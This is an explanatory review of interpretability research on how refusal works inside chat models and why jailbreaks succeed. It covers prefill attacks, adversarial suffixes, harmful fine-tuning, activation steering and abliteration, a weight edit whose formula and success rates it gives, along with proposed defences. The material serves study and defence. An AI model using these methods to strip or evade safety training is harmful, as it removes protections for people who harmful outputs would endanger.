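# The refusal direction and shallow safety alignment: what happens inside a language model when a jailbreak works

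## What happens when a chat model refuses, and what is a jailbreak?

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developer has trained to be helpful and to turn down requests for serious harm. If someone asks it for help with a crime, it will normally give a refusal, which is a short apology and perhaps a reason. A jailbreak is any technique that makes the model give the harmful answer anyway.

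FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests the safeguards of AI models, reports in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that leading models refuse direct requests for harmful help virtually 100% of the time. But it can take little to stop a chat model from refusing. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave harmful instructions to Vicuna-13B, an open chat model of that year, and it refused 99% of them. When they added a string of near-gibberish to each instruction, it refused only 16%. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) began the replies of two chat models with the opening of a harmful answer, which raised the share of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%. They also briefly trained one of the two, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 100 harmful examples. After six updates to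 its weights, the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Those models are old now, and newer ones vary a lot. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98–100% of attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, compares four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. But a hosted model also has protections besides its own refusals. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Fable 5 that detect and block dangerous uses in cybersecurity, so a good result for the whole product is only weak evidence about the model itself.

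### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. For a request x and a reply made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is therefore a product:

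P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A harmful reply can be unlikely just because its opening is unlikely. Suppose that, for some harmful request, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the reply opens with words of agreement, and a 90% chance that a reply with that opening goes on to be harmful. By that route, the model gives a harmful answer about once in 1,100 tries. But the probability of each later token depends only on the tokens before it, regardless of who wrote them. If an attacker supplies the opening, the chance of a harmful answer rises to 90%. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) formalises the attack by fixing the first k tokens and drawing the rest, from token k + 1 onward, from the model's own distribution.

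### The residual stream and the chat template

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned code for the token, and each layer adds its output, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers so far.

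A layer has two parts. Its attention heads take information from one token's residual stream and add it to a later token's. The other part, a small neural network called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Researchers call the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer an "activation".

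Before a chat model receives a request, software wraps it in a chat template, which puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls everything after the request the post-instruction tokens. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a token in the middle of the request carries no information about the words after it. The post-instruction tokens come after the full request and before the reply, and the model predicts the reply's first token from the last of them. If the model has computed something that determines whether it will refuse, these tokens are a sensible place to look for it.

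### What it means for a concept to be a direction

If a residual stream had only two numbers, every request would be a dot on a sheet of graph paper. Harmful requests might cluster around (3, 1) and harmless ones around (1, 1). The arrow from the harmless cluster to the harmful one, which points straight to the right, is a direction. A new request at (2.8, 4) lies about as far along this direction as the harmful requests, whatever its second number is. The second number can represent something else, such as the language of the request. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, so they have room for many directions. The idea that models store concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

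To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposites. To find out whether activations hold some property, they train a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of an activation's numbers with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Testing that requires an intervention such as steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing the output. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, point out that adding too little has no effect, while adding too much turns the output to nonsense.

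### How developers train refusal

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of a huge body of text. That objective doesn't reward refusing. The developer then turns the base model into an aligned model, usually in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate replies that people have written, including refusals of harmful requests. The second is preference training, in which it learns from judgements about which replies are better. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own replies, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scores well, and refusing a harmful request scores higher than complying.

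Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and aligned versions of two models. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output 68.6% of the time, and the aligned version never did. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

The common claim that base models don't refuse is not quite right, since base Llama-2-7B gave no harmful output in almost a third of the cases above. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models, which refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining text could well be part of the reason, but LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were blunter, and steering often made it respond that it didn't understand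 or couldn't help. Base models don't refuse dependably, but at least some of the machinery for refusal is present before safety training starts.

The standard measure of how much safety training changed a model's predictions is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For each possible next token, researchers take the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities and multiply it by the first model's probability, then add up the results. If an aligned model gives 90% to a refusing word and 10% to an agreeing one, and the base model gives 50% to each, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Because models write token by token, researchers can compute the divergence separately at each position in a reply.

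### Jailbreaks sorted by the access they need

Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully under attack. But they count successes differently. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether an answer was harmful. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, treated any coherent reply as a success unless a classifier labeled it a refusal. Struppek and colleagues allowed each attack five tries per request and counted a success if any try worked. These differences make rates from different papers hard to compare, so the safest comparisons are between conditions within one paper.

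The simplest attacks require only the ability to send the model text. In some, the user sets up a role-play or argues the model into helping. Others reframe the task. FAR.AI found that many leading models that refused to help with a crime would readily try to persuade other people to commit it. Translating the prompt can also be enough. Ifebi and colleagues tested 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the attacks succeeded about 8% of the time in widely used languages such as English and Spanish, but 100% of the time in Yoruba.

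Adversarial suffixes are also plain text, but a computer search finds them. The search usually tries to make the model as likely as possible to start its answer by agreeing, with the expectation that the rest will follow. Success rates vary widely between models. In a comparison by Arditi and colleagues, suffixes tailored to each request succeeded 34.5% of the time against Llama-2 7B and 79.5% against Qwen 7B, compared with 0% and 7% for plain requests. The most common search method needs access to the weights of at least one model. Zou and colleagues say the suffix they used transfers to other models, while Arditi and colleagues consider it unclear how well suffixes found on open models work on closed ones.

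A second group of attacks needs some control over how the model generates its reply. The prefilling attack starts the model's reply with words of agreement. Struppek and colleagues tried this on recent open-weight models from six developers, and all of them complied, often on more than 95% of requests. Attackers can also vary the sampling settings, or just repeat the request, until the model produces an unlikely opening. When the same team sent each request 115 times to a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, using no other technique, the model gave at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests.

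Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a developer that offers training as a service. The 100-example attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat used fine-tuning, and earlier work that Qi and colleagues cite found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

Attackers with the deepest access can change the model's activations while it runs or edit its weights directly. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found a direction for happiness in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, and adding it to the model's activations raised compliance with harmful instructions from 0% to 100%. The best-known weight edit is abliteration, which prevents the model from producing activations along its refusal direction. Anyone can use all of these attacks on a model with open weights, and whoever runs the model can also switch off any outside filter. That is why most of the evidence about what happens inside a jailbroken model comes from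 open models.

### What researchers believed before June 2024

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the influential Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only selects the style and format in which it uses them with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples involved refusing a harmful request, in whole or in part, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. This was a small test of one model, but if 13 examples can teach a model to refuse fairly often, it is less surprising that 100 can undo that training.

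The hypothesis has had critics, partly because nobody had clearly defined "knowledge" or "format". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) restate it as the claim that, given the pretrained model, a very short program is enough to reach high performance on many hard tasks. For some tasks they needed only 151 kilobytes. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, so their result applies to refusal only by analogy.

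The other line of work was representation engineering, Zou and colleagues' name for reading and controlling a model through directions in its activations. They used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to extract a direction for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, and it distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. The accuracy stayed above 90% when they added jailbreaks, including the suffix that usually stopped the model from refusing. So the jailbreak did not work by making the request look harmless to the model. When they strengthened the harmfulness signal on requests where it was already present, refusals under the suffix attack rose from 16% to 83%. These results did not explain how recognizing harm leads to refusal, or why that step fails so easily.

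In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. The same month, Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of the reply, which they called shallow safety alignment.

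## How can one direction inside a model control refusal?

Arditi and colleagues first reported the refusal direction in an AI Alignment Forum post in April 2024, two months before the full paper. They studied 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

### Finding the direction

They started with 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. They ran them all through the model and recorded the residual stream at the post-instruction tokens, between the request and the reply. For each layer and each of those tokens, they averaged the activations on the harmful requests (μ), averaged those on the harmless requests (ν), and subtracted:

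r = μ − ν

The difference-in-means vector is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to any one request, leaving whatever differs consistently between the two sets. That can include topic or tone as well as harm, so the choice of harmless requests matters. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) used harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones and found that the subtraction gave no direction that controlled refusal.

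Every combination of layer and token gives a candidate vector, so Arditi and colleagues had to choose one. They tested the candidates on a separate validation set, looking for a vector that caused refusals when added, and that stopped refusals when removed while hardly changing the model's predictions on harmless requests. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might represent only the first word of a refusal, and removing it would just stop the model from writing that word.

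### Adding it and taking it away

To add the direction, they changed each activation x at the layer where they had found the vector:

x′ = x + r

To remove it, they first scaled r to length 1, which gives the unit vector r̂, and then subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The second operation, directional ablation, was applied at every layer because a later layer could otherwise add the direction back. Addition needs only one layer because the residual stream carries whatever is added to it forward to later layers.

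Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the average activation is (5, 6) on harmful requests and (2, 2) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average lies 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 units along r̂, and the harmless average lies 2.8 units along it. Ablation subtracts 7.8 × (0.6, 0.8) from the first and 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) from the second. Both end up at (0.32, −0.24), so they no longer differ along r̂. Adding r instead moves the harmless average from (2, 2) to (5, 6), where the harmful average was.

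Ablation also moved the average for harmless requests from 2.8 units along the axis to zero, so it can disturb the model's behaviour on requests the model would never have refused.

In their main test of ablation, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. After ablation, the models rarely refused and often gave harmful answers. For the opposite test, the researchers added the vector while the models processed 100 harmless requests. The models normally answered these requests, but refused them when the vector was added.

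The same vector stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, and the models still wrote coherent text without it. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction is part of how these models come to refuse. Either test alone would be less convincing, because removing the direction might stop refusals by damaging something else that refusal needs, and adding it might push the model into a state it never reaches by itself. The results are weaker evidence that nothing else is involved, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

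### Making the change permanent

Everything in the residual stream gets there through a matrix. The embedding matrix supplies the starting vector, and every attention block and MLP ends in a matrix whose output the model adds to the stream. If none of those outputs has a component along r̂, their sum can't have one either. So the subtraction can happen once, in the weights, instead of every time the model runs:

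W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

For any input, W′ produces the output of W minus the part along r̂. The edited model is an ordinary model file that runs on standard software, and making it requires no training or examples of harmful answers.

The equivalence isn't exact in every architecture. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 rescale each number in a layer's output separately before adding the output to the residual stream, which restores part of the removed direction. In the two-number example, the output (4, −3) has no component along (0.6, 0.8), but doubling the first number gives (8, −3), which has a component of 2.4 along that direction.

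Arditi and colleagues also tested the weight edit on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The results depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. Edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Edited Qwen 7B did so for 79.2% with its default prompt and 74.8% without it. The models probably differed because Llama 2's default prompt includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. An edited model can apparently still follow a written instruction to be safe, even after losing its tendency to refuse without one.

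The edit changed scores only slightly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but consistently lowered them on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues note that some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

### What an adversarial suffix does to the direction

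Researchers also used the refusal direction to study a jailbreak that doesn't change the model's weights. They chose one adversarial suffix that got Qwen 1.8B to answer many harmful requests, and compared the model's activations with and without it. At the last token before the reply, the activations for harmful requests normally lie far along the refusal direction. With the suffix added, they lay about where the activations for harmless requests do. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect.

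Arditi and colleagues then identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Without the suffix, these heads attended mainly to the harmful request. With it, much of their attention shifted to the suffix, so they carried less information from the request to the position where the model starts its answer. They tested only one suffix on one small model and don't claim that the result extends further. Other researchers explain suffixes by the agreeing words that the search for a suffix aims to produce, which is compatible with this account.

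They also say that they had no evidence about closed models or models much larger than the ones they tested, and that they chose the vector using rules of thumb, so a better method might find a better vector. Nor did they know what the direction means. "Refusal direction" describes what happens when someone adds or removes it, and the model might be using it to represent harm, danger or something with no simple name. Later work has found a separate harmfulness direction.

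### Abliteration

Hobbyists began applying the weight edit within weeks of the forum post. FailSpy, the pseudonymous developer of an early tool, called the edited models "abliterated", a blend of "ablated" and "obliterated", to distinguish them from the "uncensored" models that people were already making by fine-tuning. Maxime Labonne popularised the name in June 2024 with *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, an article on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

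Such models are now easy to find. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) reports that an account called huihui-ai keeps the largest public catalogue of them. Its edited version of Qwen3.5-27B has had more than 200,000 downloads.

The developer of one popular tool reports that removing a direction works less and less well on new models. Young tested this in November 2026 on an older and a newer model from each of several families. He gave every method the same number of attempts and a limit on how far it could change the model's predictions, then measured how many of 972 harmful requests the edited model still refused. The table gives his results for the four pairs of larger models. The third column shows the lowest refusal figure among three direction-based methods, and the last column shows the figure for a newer method that adjusts the weights without estimating a direction.

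| Model | Refusals before editing | After removing directions | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (older) | 76.8% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (newer) | 89.9% | 14.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B (older) | 88.3% | 45.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B (newer) | 89.3% | 40.4% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B (older) | 83.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (newer) | 84.1% | 41.7% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 (older) | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
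| Mistral Small 3.2 (newer) | 73.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Only the OLMo pair clearly fits the claim about directions. Most of these figures come from a single run, and repeated runs on smaller models varied by about nine percentage points. More importantly, a model that resists a limited attempt may not resist a longer one. Young also tested edited models that other people had published. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%. These versions' predictions differed more from the original models' than those of his own edited versions did, but their average scores on ability tests were within a point of the originals'.

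### What the edit costs

The results of abliteration depend on the model and the tool, although people who share abliterated models often present them as the original minus the refusals. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four tools on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The one tool with published refusal counts left between 2 and 54 refusals per 100 harmful requests, depending on the model. Young counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which probably overstates the number because some models answer a harmful question and attach a disclaimer.

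The largest side effects were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the change in score ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some machinery. But both extremes come from the same model, Yi-1.5-9B, edited with different tools, so editing that model doesn't necessarily cause the loss. The tool that raised the score may also have removed less refusal, but the paper doesn't report whether it did.

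Fafuła looked for changes in judgement instead of ability. He had models play the research director of an investment fund and predict whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. He used 18 weeks of data and collected five answers per question from the original and abliterated versions of two models, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

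The abliterated versions still answered differently. They predicted a market rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Qwen3, both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, went down by 0.008 for Gemma and up by 0.109 for Qwen. None of the versions showed any real skill at predicting the market.

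The study used only one task, in Polish, and both edited models came from huihui-ai, whose exact method isn't public. It also included no comparison with an edit along a random direction, so it is hard to know whether removing refusal made the models more optimistic or whether any edit of that size would have had a similar effect. Either way, someone who uses an abliterated model to make decisions shouldn't assume it will decide as the original would.

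### Teaching a model to refuse at greater length

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that the edit works so well because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic, which concentrates the refusal signal in one place. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each response gave a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then the ethical reasons for it. They fine-tuned three small chat models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers.

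They then recomputed the refusal direction for each retrained model and used it to abliterate that model. The retrained models still refused 90.9% to 96.7% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% to 20.7% for ordinary models after the same edit. Retraining did little damage to the models' general abilities, but the edit damaged them more than it did ordinary models. Llama-2 7B's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and about a tenth of its replies were incoherent. A defender might welcome that, since an attacker gets a worse model. It also makes the refusal rates slightly harder to interpret, because a garbled reply can be mistaken for a safe one.

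It is less certain whether the longer refusals spread the signal out. The edit shrank the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests by 38% in ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by only 13% in the retrained version. More of the difference survived in the retrained model, but that doesn't show where the model represents refusal.

A bigger gap is that the tests always used the same kind of attack. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *INSEP*, and their own benchmark shows why it matters, although it doesn't include extended refusals. They tested six published defences and one of their own against five attacks on eight models, and gave each a combined score for harm, reply quality and retained knowledge. One published defence, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is ablated. According to Young's review, it cut the success rate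 of such an attack from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B. In the benchmark, ReFAT averaged 0.39, below the 0.47 for models with no defence.

Training a model against abliteration can help somewhat. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, simulated abliteration during training and cut its success from 93% to 49% on one model. Brugere and colleagues got further by making harmful and harmless activations overlap along the difference-in-means direction, so that subtracting the averages yields little of use. Their method averaged 0.80, but the attackers' requests largely overlapped with those used in training, and nobody in the study tried to design a new attack against the finished defence.

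### Does abliteration make open models more dangerous?

Arditi and colleagues think their method barely changes the risk of releasing a model's weights, because anyone with the weights could already remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues needed only 100 examples to do so. Arditi and colleagues concede that their method makes removing the safeguards slightly easier. Removing the refusal direction from a 70-billion-parameter model cost them less than $5 in computing, and they didn't need harmful answers to train it on.

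Others are more worried about abliteration. Abu Shairah and colleagues consider it more concerning than jailbreaks that work through the prompt. Brugere and colleagues stress that an attacker with open weights can work offline for as long as they like, whereas the provider of a hosted model can monitor users and revoke their access. Young wrote in 2025 that if anyone with the weights and a tutorial can remove alignment, it only slows attackers down and can't be relied on for security.

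Arditi and colleagues' argument is strongest for skilled attackers, who had other options, and weaker for everyone else, because downloading a model that someone else has edited takes no skill. But people were sharing uncensored fine-tuned models before abliteration existed, so some of these downloads would have happened anyway.

The edit also doesn't give a model new abilities. In one experiment described in Young's 2026 review, removing a direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The danger of an abliterated model therefore depends mostly on what the original could do, and open models can do far more now than in 2024. Even a perfect defence against abliteration wouldn't stop an attacker from going back to harmful fine-tuning, which Brugere and colleagues treat as a separate threat and do not test.

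## Is there only one such direction, and does it mean "harmful"?

Arditi and colleagues left open whether the refusal direction they found is the only one and what it represents. If a model has several separate routes to refusal, its refusals might be harder to disable. If it still internally represents a request as harmful when it fails to refuse, a defender could detect that representation.

### Searching for other directions

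Subtracting averages gives just one vector per layer and token, so it can miss other directions that would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues instead used optimisation to search for directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely. Removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests while hardly changing its predictions on harmless ones, as measured by KL divergence.

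Ablating the optimised directions stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and did less damage. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Qwen2.5-14B's TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while ablating the optimised one lowered it only to 67.9. So part of the TruthfulQA drop that Arditi and colleagues noticed probably came from their choice of vector rather than from the loss of refusal.

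The same team then looked for regions, which they call concept cones, in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains every direction you can make by adding positive amounts of a few perpendicular directions. On graph paper, "right" and "up" span a cone that contains every direction between them. Negative amounts don't count, because subtracting a refusal direction weakens refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, and more of these directions did little to stop refusals when the cone had more dimensions. Cones with many dimensions worked better in bigger models, possibly because the residual stream is larger, with 5,120 numbers per token in Qwen2.5-14B compared with 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

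A cone doesn't prove that a model has several mechanisms for refusal, even though its directions are perpendicular, since they could all act on the same one. Removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves the part along the other unchanged at that point. But the next layer then works on the altered activation, and because layers aren't linear, it may add less of the other direction than it otherwise would. The researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

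They therefore defined a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed. Attack success fell with each further direction they found, but all of them worked better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together stopped refusals more often than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce this gain, which suggests that the independent directions contribute different things.

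An optimiser can also find a direction that controls refusal but that the model never uses by itself. To check, the team searched for adversarial suffixes that would suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes they found jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so text input alone can at least affect that direction. The search for directions still had a weakness. Its target answers and refusals were text that the model wrote while the team manipulated the difference-in-means direction, so every direction they found had to reproduce the same behaviour. This may have hidden mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

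Having several refusal directions doesn't give a model a backup. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) ablated only the difference-in-means direction, and the attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 92% in Llama 3 8B and from 1.5% to 60% in Gemma 2 9B. They call this kind of refusal "fail-open" because the model complies when one part fails.

### Eleven kinds of refusal, one control knob

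Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, for instance because information is missing or the user asks for something the model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues collected 11 categories of requests that models decline, including several kinds of harmful ones. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each category in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

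The directions clearly differed between categories. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. When the researchers recomputed a direction from other requests in the same category, the similarity was usually above 0.95, so chance differences between samples don't explain the gap. The directions for harmful or inappropriate requests were more similar to one another than to those for impossible or unclear requests.

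Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. At the weakest setting, Gemma refused about 90% or more of the requests it should refuse and 20–29% of harmless ones. At the strongest, it refused nearly everything, including 88–100% of harmless requests. Some directions only needed steering at a higher strength to produce similar results. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led Gemma to refuse 100% of the requests it should refuse and 66% of harmless ones at strength 60. The direction for help with crimes led it to refuse 98% of the requests it should refuse and 66% of harmless ones at strength 30.

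The choice of direction affected the wording of the refusals more. In Gemma, steering along the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person always produced refusals about what an AI can't do, while directions derived from harmful requests mostly produced refusals about safety. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where both kinds of direction usually produced refusals about safety.

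Removing a direction had different effects from adding one. When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories worked far better, stopping between 69.5% and 87.1% of all refusals, depending on the model.

Many different directions can trigger refusal through the same component of the activation. Suppose an activation has three numbers, where the first determines whether the model refuses and the other two determine what reason it gives. Let the safety direction be (1, 1, 0) and the direction for unclear requests be (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is only 0.5, but adding either one raises the first number by the same amount, so both cause refusals equally well.

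An unclear request might have the activation (1, 0, 1). Ablating the safety direction gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), which leaves half of the refusal signal. Ablating the average of the two directions, (1, 0.5, 0.5), gives (0, −0.5, 0.5), which leaves none. Real models are messier, but the experiments found the same pattern.

The size of the shared part is less clear. On a common set of requests from all 11 categories, ablating the safety direction stopped only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the other test, where safety refusals nearly disappeared. But ablating the mixed direction worked much better in all three models, so some shared part almost certainly exists.

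Joad and colleagues looked for it with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream. Because only a few are active at a time, researchers can often work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

The dictionary for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer. For each category, the team listed the 1,000 features whose activity best distinguished refused requests from harmless ones that the model answered. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. Others were specific to a few categories, such as features for requests to transcribe audio or to write threats. Steering with the average direction of ten top features reproduced the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while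 random features had a much weaker effect.

The overlap is probably somewhat inflated, because 10 of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison. Not all of the shared features represent harm. One responded to requests for malware in one dataset and to requests with a missing attachment in another.

### Newer models and models that reason

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, but a single direction can still be enough to control refusal in a newer model. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that ablating one direction in Qwen3-14B raised attack success to 91%, and that adding it to harmless requests reduced compliance to 1%. But some of the newer models that Young tested resisted limited attempts to remove directions.

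Reasoning models add a complication because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Steering reversed 39% of the model's refusals when the researchers kept its original reasoning, 70% when they deleted it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. After they turned the steering off, the new reasoning alone preserved 48% of that last effect.

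Later tokens can attend to the written reasoning, so a refusal there can persist despite a change to the activations. Single-direction control can still work well in this model, but only if it also changes the reasoning. The result comes from one fairly small model and may not hold for the much larger reasoning models now in use.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, so it might mean "harmful". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing two positions: the last token of the request, and the last token of the chat template before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by both positions, but they hold different information.

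Ordinary examples can't separate harm from refusal, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The team therefore looked at the model's mistakes: harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. When the model answered a harmful request, the activation at the last token of the request was close to those of other harmful requests, but the activation at the last template token was close to those of harmless requests the model had answered. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse.

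Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction as the difference in means at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse, so ordinary steering couldn't show that they had different meanings.

To tell the two directions apart, the team asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. This is a reply-inversion test, because the model has to use a word of agreement to report harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", and reversing the direction on a harmful request changed "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer for harmless requests at "No". It also changed "Certainly" to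 "No" for harmful ones, the opposite of what a direction meaning "harmful" should do.

One reader objected that a model that says "No" has answered the question, not declined it. If so, the refusal direction failed to cause a refusal in this test, which casts doubt on its name. The researchers replied that the name mainly describes the effect of steering. They think the direction makes the model produce words with the sense of refusal, and that the context determines which words. They accepted that this may be shallower than truly declining, and left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all. The objection is a good reason not to take the name too literally, but it isn't evidence that the direction means "harmful".

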